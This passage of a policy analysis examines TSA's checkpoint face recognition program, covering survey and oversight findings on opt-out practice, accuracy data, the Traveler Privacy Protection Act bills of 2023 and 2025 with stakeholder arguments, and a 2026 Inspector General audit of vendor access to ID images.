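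GAO had a more favorable view of TSA's early pilots. HSToday reported that GAO staff in Atlanta saw signs in English and Spanish at the entrance to the test lanes, and TSA officials there to answer questions. That was a good way to run a pilot, but it is much harder to do at hundreds of airports.

### The Oversight Board's findings

The best official evidence on TSA's larger program is a May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog that had been studying airport face recognition since 2019. The staff recommended that the scans stay voluntary and that TSA be more open about them. TSA's written policies on notice and opting out were sound, but in a passage van der Velde quotes, the staff reported evidence that they "have historically not been implemented consistently."

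Between May 2023 and February 2024, 97 complaints to TSA mentioned face recognition. TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, so these were roughly one in 6,000. The count may understate the problem, because TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, and travelers who don't know that the photograph is optional have no reason to complain about not being offered a choice.

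DHS's 2023 face recognition policy required the department's privacy office to review TSA's program for compliance, but the office had not done so, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). DHS later took the policy off its website. The PCLOB staff, like Stanley, couldn't tell whether it still applied and asked DHS to clarify.

The accuracy findings mostly favor TSA. Buolamwini and colleagues reproduce the figures for the algorithm used in one-to-one matching in 2024. It failed to recognize West African travelers 0.21% of the time, the highest false non-match rate of any group and 1.09 times the average across groups. That is about 17 more failures per 100,000 checks than the average. TSA says that when a match fails, an officer uses the standard ID check instead.

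False match rates varied more. The rate for West African women aged 65 and older was 5.36 times the rate for Central American males aged 12 to 20, but this ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. A false match at a CAT-2 means the machine has accepted someone carrying another person's ID, which is mainly a security problem. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that false matches would endanger innocent travelers if TSA added a watchlist to a gallery, because the system could then mistake a passenger for a suspect.

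### What travelers reported

The Algorithmic Justice League collected 864 responses from travelers between 2023 and June 2, 2025. It analyzed the 420 that concerned TSA checkpoints and flights from March 2024 on, when TSA considered the program fully operational. Those 420 covered 91 airports.

Anyone could answer the survey, which the League posted on its website and circulated on social media and in newsletters as part of a campaign that also told people about their right to opt out. 49 of the 420 responses came from Boston, the League's home city. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all air travelers. More than half of the respondents asked to opt out, which is probably far above the usual share.

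Of the 237 who asked, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure. If the survey attracted people with complaints, the usual success rate is probably higher than this 82%. So a traveler who knows about the option and asks for it will usually get it.

The results are worse for TSA among the 174 people who didn't ask. Of these, 83 didn't know they could decline, 48 said the camera had photographed them before they had the chance, and 35 were uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. Only 8 gave none of these reasons. These numbers come from a biased sample too, but the bias may partly favor TSA here, since people who follow a campaign about opting out should know more about it than the average passenger. Even so, 55.5% of all respondents had seen no sign mentioning the right to decline.

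The League's headline figure, that officers failed to tell 99% of respondents about the opt-out, is based on the four people who said an officer had sought their consent. TSA relies mainly on signs, so the figure is little help in judging whether officers were breaking the rules. The accounts of what officers did say are more serious. Twenty-nine respondents said they were told it was "too late" to opt out, and 23 said officers had given them false information, such as that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them "on a list." Another 27 described being set aside for extra manual screening after opting out, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight.

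Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported poor treatment and 64 reported respect, with two reporting both. Some travelers had no trouble opting out. When one in Las Vegas asked to opt out, the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

Twelve senators made similar complaints to the Inspector General in November 2024. Their offices had received "numerous anecdotal reports" of officers who became belligerent or didn't know the rule, according to Legal Insurrection's *TSA Facial Recognition Scanning Spreading*, and they complained that TSA put opt-out signs where people were unlikely to notice them. The senators' reports and the survey both come from people who chose to speak up, and nobody has yet surveyed a random sample of passengers. Together with the Oversight Board's findings, though, they make it hard to dismiss the refusals as a few bad encounters.

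### TSA's reply

Under TSA's policy, travelers may decline the photograph "without recourse" (apparently meaning without penalty) and keep their place in line, and the alternative check "will not take longer." The agency says it posts signs about this and is adding clearer language to the CAT-2 screens. The survey partly supports the claim of progress, since a larger share of respondents reported seeing opt-out signs after March 2024 than before.

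TSA also argued that notice was adequate. In a 2020 privacy assessment, it acknowledged the risk that passengers would not know they were being photographed, but considered the risk mitigated because posing for a camera is "completely overt and obvious" and because there would be signs. The first reason misses the ACLU's point, because a passenger can see the camera and still assume that posing for it is compulsory, especially when a uniformed officer is giving the instructions.

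Information about the privacy protections for Touchless ID is hard to find. Buolamwini and colleagues followed TSA's directions to it and reached a list of 48 privacy assessments. The one on face recognition was 40th, titled "Travel Document Checker Automation."

Requiring travelers to opt in would fix much of this. The officer could ask before turning on the camera, and people who want the scan could still have it. Each check would take somewhat longer and fewer people would probably participate, but the program would be voluntary in the usual sense.

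### Whether the right will last

In March 2023 David Pekoske, then TSA's administrator, said the agency would eventually require biometrics. His statement is better evidence for Stanley's prediction of mandatory scans than the body-scanner precedent is, because he ran the agency and was talking about this technology.

Pekoske's remark was not a rule, and more than three years later the scan is still optional. He has left TSA, and the Oversight Board's staff want the scan to stay optional. But the remark shows that TSA's assurances describe its current policy and shouldn't be read as a promise to keep it. Bills in Congress would write the right to refuse into law.

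For now, a citizen who declines at a TSA checkpoint should say so before the ID goes into the machine, because inserting it turns the camera on. The officer then switches the camera off and compares the passenger with the ID by eye. The passenger must still let the machine scan the ID, including its photograph, so declining keeps only the live picture out of the system. TSA says it doesn't photograph anyone under 18. Miller (2026) wrote on November 29, in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, that a traveler can opt out "almost certainly without any major repercussions." At a CBP camera, a citizen who declines shows a passport for manual inspection. Noncitizens can also decline TSA's photograph, but they can't refuse CBP's.

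### Passenger lists and immigration enforcement

Declining the photograph does not affect the other information that TSA and the airlines hold. TSA has reportedly given immigration enforcement lists of passengers' names and travel plans, which include passengers who refuse every camera. These reports are not evidence that TSA also handed over pictures from its checkpoints.

The Identity Project's *SFO "elected" to pay for DHS facial recognition system* (2026) makes two separate claims, neither of which is about CAT-2 photographs. The first is that reservation data, even for domestic flights, can reach ICE, which can use it to find travelers to detain or deport. The second is about face records from CBP's cameras at international departure gates in San Francisco. The Identity Project, an advocacy group, cites a 2012 government notice under which CBP may share those records with other parts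 of DHS, including ICE.

TSA denies using face recognition for immigration enforcement and says that Touchless ID images are not "shared with other entities." But Touchless ID sends the traveler's picture to a service that CBP runs. TSA may not count CBP, another DHS agency, as a separate entity, but a traveler worried about immigration enforcement would.

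## The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, 2023 to 2026

Travelers can refuse TSA's face scans only because TSA policy lets them. Since 2023, Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, have been trying to replace that policy with a law. They have introduced two bills, both named the Traveler Privacy Protection Act. The ACLU endorsed both, although the first would have ended face recognition at TSA checkpoints and the second would let it continue under conditions.

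### From a ban to a set of conditions

The *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2023*, introduced in the U.S. Senate that November, would have forbidden TSA to use face recognition in any airport, "for any purpose," until Congress passed a new law expressly allowing it. TSA would have had 90 days to dispose of the face data it already held. The bill made no exception for people who had signed up, so Touchless ID would have ended along with the face matching on CAT-2 machines.

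Seven senators from both parties eventually sponsored the Traveler Privacy Protection Act. *US SB3361* (2023), its entry on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, lists no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The sponsors returned on May 8, 2025 with the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, numbered S.1691. It also starts with a general prohibition, but then sets out what TSA may do. Its main terms compare with TSA's current policy as follows:

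| | TSA policy | S.1691 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary travelers | The camera takes a picture unless the traveler declines | An officer checks the ID without a face scan unless the traveler opts in |
| Enrolled travelers (PreCheck, Global Entry, NEXUS, SENTRI) | Touchless ID is for PreCheck members who sign up | TSA may scan faces, but members may opt out |
| Notice | Signs, with clearer wording coming to the screens | Signs and spoken announcements, on the way to the ID check and at it |
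| People who decline | No penalty and no lost place in line | No extra screening or other unfavorable treatment |
| Storage of photographs | Normally deleted after the check; up to 180 days in tests | One-to-one: until the check is done. One-to-many: until 24 hours after scheduled departure. Tests: up to 90 days, enrolled travelers only |

The biggest change is that ordinary travelers would no longer be scanned by default. TSA would need a clear yes before each scan, and neither standing in line nor accepting general terms of service would count as one. The rule would also prohibit officers from photographing travelers before they had a chance to object, which respondents to the Algorithmic Justice League's survey often complained about.

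The bill would let TSA compare an ordinary traveler's face only with the photograph on the ID the traveler handed over. That would rule out the watchlist checks and one-to-many searches in Stanley's forecast. The bill would also bar TSA from using face recognition to track or identify passengers anywhere else in the airport.

The bill would give enrolled travelers less protection. TSA could compare their faces with other photographs when necessary to run the program they had joined, unless they opted out. Touchless ID is now opt-in, so in this respect the bill would allow TSA to be less careful than it is today.

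GAO would have to report to Congress every year on whether face recognition improves security, passengers' experience and costs. The report would also cover errors and any research on bias by age, race, ethnicity and sex. It would be public, though GAO could add a classified annex.

The bill's detailed rules on notices, including a ban on steering people toward one option, refer only to the clause on enrolled travelers. Another clause covers people who arrive without acceptable ID, and it is unclear whether TSA could scan them without consent. The bill also gives travelers no right to sue if TSA breaks the rules.

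More seriously, the bill would bar TSA from sharing biometric information collected through face recognition with anyone outside the agency, and Touchless ID depends on CBP's matching service. The sponsors evidently meant to let enrolled travelers use one-to-many matching, since the bill defines it as a comparison with data accessible to DHS. But on a strict reading, the bill would stop Touchless ID as TSA has built it.

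### What the ACLU gained and gave up

When the first bill appeared, the ACLU said it had been recommending such a ban for years. Cody Venzke, its senior policy counsel, called the bill "incredibly important" and "incredibly simple." In *Before Busy Summer Travel Season*, a May 2025 release from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, Venzke endorsed the narrower bill but still urged governments at all levels to "freeze this technology's use."

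On July 29, 2025, the ACLU, EPIC, Fight for the Future and the Project On Government Oversight wrote to the Commerce Committee (ACLU, 2025). They stressed that the bill was not a ban and would "largely codify and improve upon current practices." Venzke's statement in May suggests that the ACLU had not changed its mind about face recognition and was settling for what it might get.

It stood to gain limits that a new TSA administrator could not remove by rewriting a policy. The ban had not advanced, and TSA had meanwhile kept deploying more machines.

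Under the 2023 bill, TSA would have had to persuade Congress that it needed face recognition before using it again. S.1691 dropped that burden of proof and would have Congress approve face scans at checkpoints, subject to conditions. If it passed, the ACLU could no longer complain that TSA had gone ahead without clear permission.

This seems a reasonable trade. For ordinary travelers, S.1691 would block the compulsory scans and watchlist checks that worried Stanley most. The ACLU gave up its opposition to simple one-to-one matching, the part of its position that its own analyst had found hardest to defend.

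However, the coalition's description doesn't quite match the text of the introduced bill. The letter mentions a guaranteed right to opt *out*, but under the bill ordinary travelers would have to opt *in*. It also mentions a requirement to train officers, which the bill does not contain. The senators may have prepared a different version for the committee, since a letter of the same date from two biometrics trade groups, the Security Industry Association and the International Biometrics + Identity Association (SIA and IBIA (2025)), referred to the "bill/substitute." If a substitute made opting out the rule for everyone, the ACLU would have been giving up a good deal more, because TSA already promises travelers that they can opt out.

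### The industry's objections

On July 28, a day before the coalition wrote, airline, airport and travel groups jointly asked the committee to reject the bill. The ACLU quoted them as calling it a "blanket ban" with "very limited exceptions." That fairly describes how the bill is drafted but not what it would do, since any traveler who wanted a face scan could still have one.

The travel groups also warned of costs. They estimated that eliminating or severely restricting face recognition would force TSA to spend nearly 75% of its budget on its workforce, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much TSA already spends on staff. The bill would leave the machines in place. An opt-in rule would probably mean more checks by eye, but officers were doing nearly all checks that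 way two years earlier.

According to the ACLU, the travel groups feared the bill would threaten CBP's technology, the airlines' electronic gates, the REAL ID standards for driver's licenses and the new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. The ACLU answered that the bill regulates neither CBP nor airlines and has nothing to do with REAL ID or shoes. The bill's text supports this, because every restriction applies to TSA's administrator. Noncitizens would still have to let CBP photograph them under its 2025 rule, and airlines could keep using face recognition at their own counters and bag drops. But the ACLU's answer was a little too simple, because Touchless ID depends heavily on CBP.

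SIA and IBIA made a more careful argument. The bill would require "equal ability" to choose either kind of check and would forbid "less favorable" conditions for people who decline, without defining either phrase. The trade groups feared that TSA might have to run separate lines. They also argued that an ID check without biometrics necessarily takes more time and staff, so a strict reading could make the bill a "de facto ban."

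The trade groups' objection contradicts TSA's assurance to travelers that the alternative "will not take longer." If that assurance is correct, the equal-treatment clause would burden TSA very little at a CAT-2. The objection is stronger for Touchless ID, which attracts members by offering a dedicated lane. Someone who opted out and had to join a longer line could plausibly call that less favorable treatment. The committee could have addressed this by defining the terms.

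### How good the coalition's evidence was

The coalition's best argument was that travelers have these protections only "by grace of TSA policy." SIA and IBIA replied that TSA already has an extensive governance policy covering privacy, oversight and testing. That doesn't answer the argument, because TSA can change the policy, and Pekoske had said it eventually would.

The coalition's argument about accuracy was weaker. It warned that even a small difference in accuracy, multiplied across millions of daily travelers, could lead to tens of thousands of people being wrongly flagged. At SIA and IBIA's figure of 2.5 million travelers a day, a difference between groups would have to be at least 0.4 percentage points to affect even 10,000 people daily. In the Oversight Board's figures for TSA's 2024 one-to-one algorithm, the failure rate for the worst-served group was only about 0.017 percentage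 points above the average. Even if all 2.5 million travelers belonged to that group, the gap would add a little over 400 failures a day.

The coalition also cited a 2022 study of skin tone by DHS's Science and Technology Directorate. By the coalition's account, the median system in that study missed the accuracy threshold for people with darker skin, and some systems' accuracy differed by 10% depending on skin tone. Gaps that large would certainly produce the numbers in the letter, but results for the median system or the worst ones are little evidence about the product TSA uses. The Oversight Board's figures are newer and specific to TSA.

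TSA's accuracy claims have gaps too. It cites NIST tests with false match rates below 0.001%, and a DHS review in January 2025 found its technology highly accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). According to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), GAO found in 2024 that accuracy had improved in the laboratory but that few researchers had studied how such systems perform in the field. Bad lighting or a badly placed camera could raise real failure rates and perhaps make them more unequal. The yearly GAO report in S.1691 would help settle this question.

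The coalition's last complaint was that TSA had offered no evidence that face recognition makes travel safer or faster. The complaint about safety had good support. The Oversight Board's staff could not evaluate the safety gain because TSA had no count of the impostors it caught and no estimate of those it missed, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. The union that represents 47,000 TSA officers endorsed the bill and argued that TSA had not demonstrated a security benefit, though the union has its own reasons to dislike automated ID checks.

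TSA and the industry say that software compares faces more accurately than people do. This is plausible, especially when the person is an officer who has been checking strangers' licenses for hours. If it is true, face recognition should catch some impostors whom officers would miss, but nobody has published how many.

Neither side offered much evidence about speed. The airlines argued that face recognition reduces bottlenecks. The coalition replied that the real bottleneck is baggage screening, so a faster ID check would only get passengers to the next line sooner. That is probably true at many checkpoints, but the coalition relied on "common experience" and gave no measurements.

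### The 2026 audit

The coalition also wrote that without meaningful oversight by independent auditors, the Inspector General or GAO, nobody could know whether TSA was keeping its promises. This was overstated in July 2025, because the Oversight Board's staff had published their report two months earlier, and the letter cites it. The Inspector General had also opened an audit that January, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*.

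The Inspector General released a public summary of that audit on September 15, 2026. It found that TSA normally erased passengers' photographs as promised, but that the CAT-2's vendor could extract ID images without TSA's knowledge, as Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images*. Bureaucracy Times reported that the vendor did this while fixing and upgrading the system, that nobody told the passengers, and that TSA had no policy on the practice, kept no log of it and could not confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies.

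The Inspector General called this a "significant weakness," as quoted in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TSA accepted all three recommendations on the subject, and one was still unresolved when the summary came out.

Less than two months earlier, a TSA spokesperson had said that the system was not designed to create a record of who passes through security, according to ABC13 Houston's *TSA says it doesn't store traveler information after security ID checks* (2026). The spokesperson may well have been sincere, but TSA could not have told the public about copies it did not know existed. The audit is therefore good evidence for the coalition's view that someone outside the agency has to check.

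It is weaker evidence for the bill. S.1691 would limit how long TSA can keep biometric information collected through face recognition and who TSA can share it with. A scan of a passport page might not count as biometric information, and the bill expressly lets TSA scan IDs. Opting out wouldn't have helped either, since people who decline the photograph must still put their ID in the machine. A rule on contractors' access would address the problem more directly.

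The Inspector General also sent covert testers to checkpoints to see whether the technology caught fake IDs and persons of interest, which could have supplied the missing evidence on security. Bureaucracy Times reports that the tests led to three findings and six recommendations, of which TSA rejected one, but the details are classified. There are good reasons not to publish details that could help people evade a checkpoint. Still, the public knows little more than before about whether the cameras work as a security measure, and a GAO report with a classified annex might not change that.

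### Stalled in committee

EPIC (2025) wrote on July 30, 2025, that the Commerce Committee planned to consider S.1691 that day. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had joined Merkley and Kennedy in asking the Inspector General to investigate TSA's program, which gave the sponsors some reason for hope. SIA and IBIA had asked the committee to wait, in part because the government had already invested more than $150 million in the checkpoint systems. Stanley had predicted this kind of entrenchment in 2020, though at boarding gates rather than checkpoints.

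The committee does not appear to have acted on the bill. In *Merkley Statement on His Bipartisan Bill to Rein in TSA Facial Recognition*, Merkley promised to "continue to push for committee consideration" and to work with stakeholders. As of September 1, 2026, LegiScan's *US SB1691* (2025) listed no action after the bill's referral in May 2025. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it a third time.
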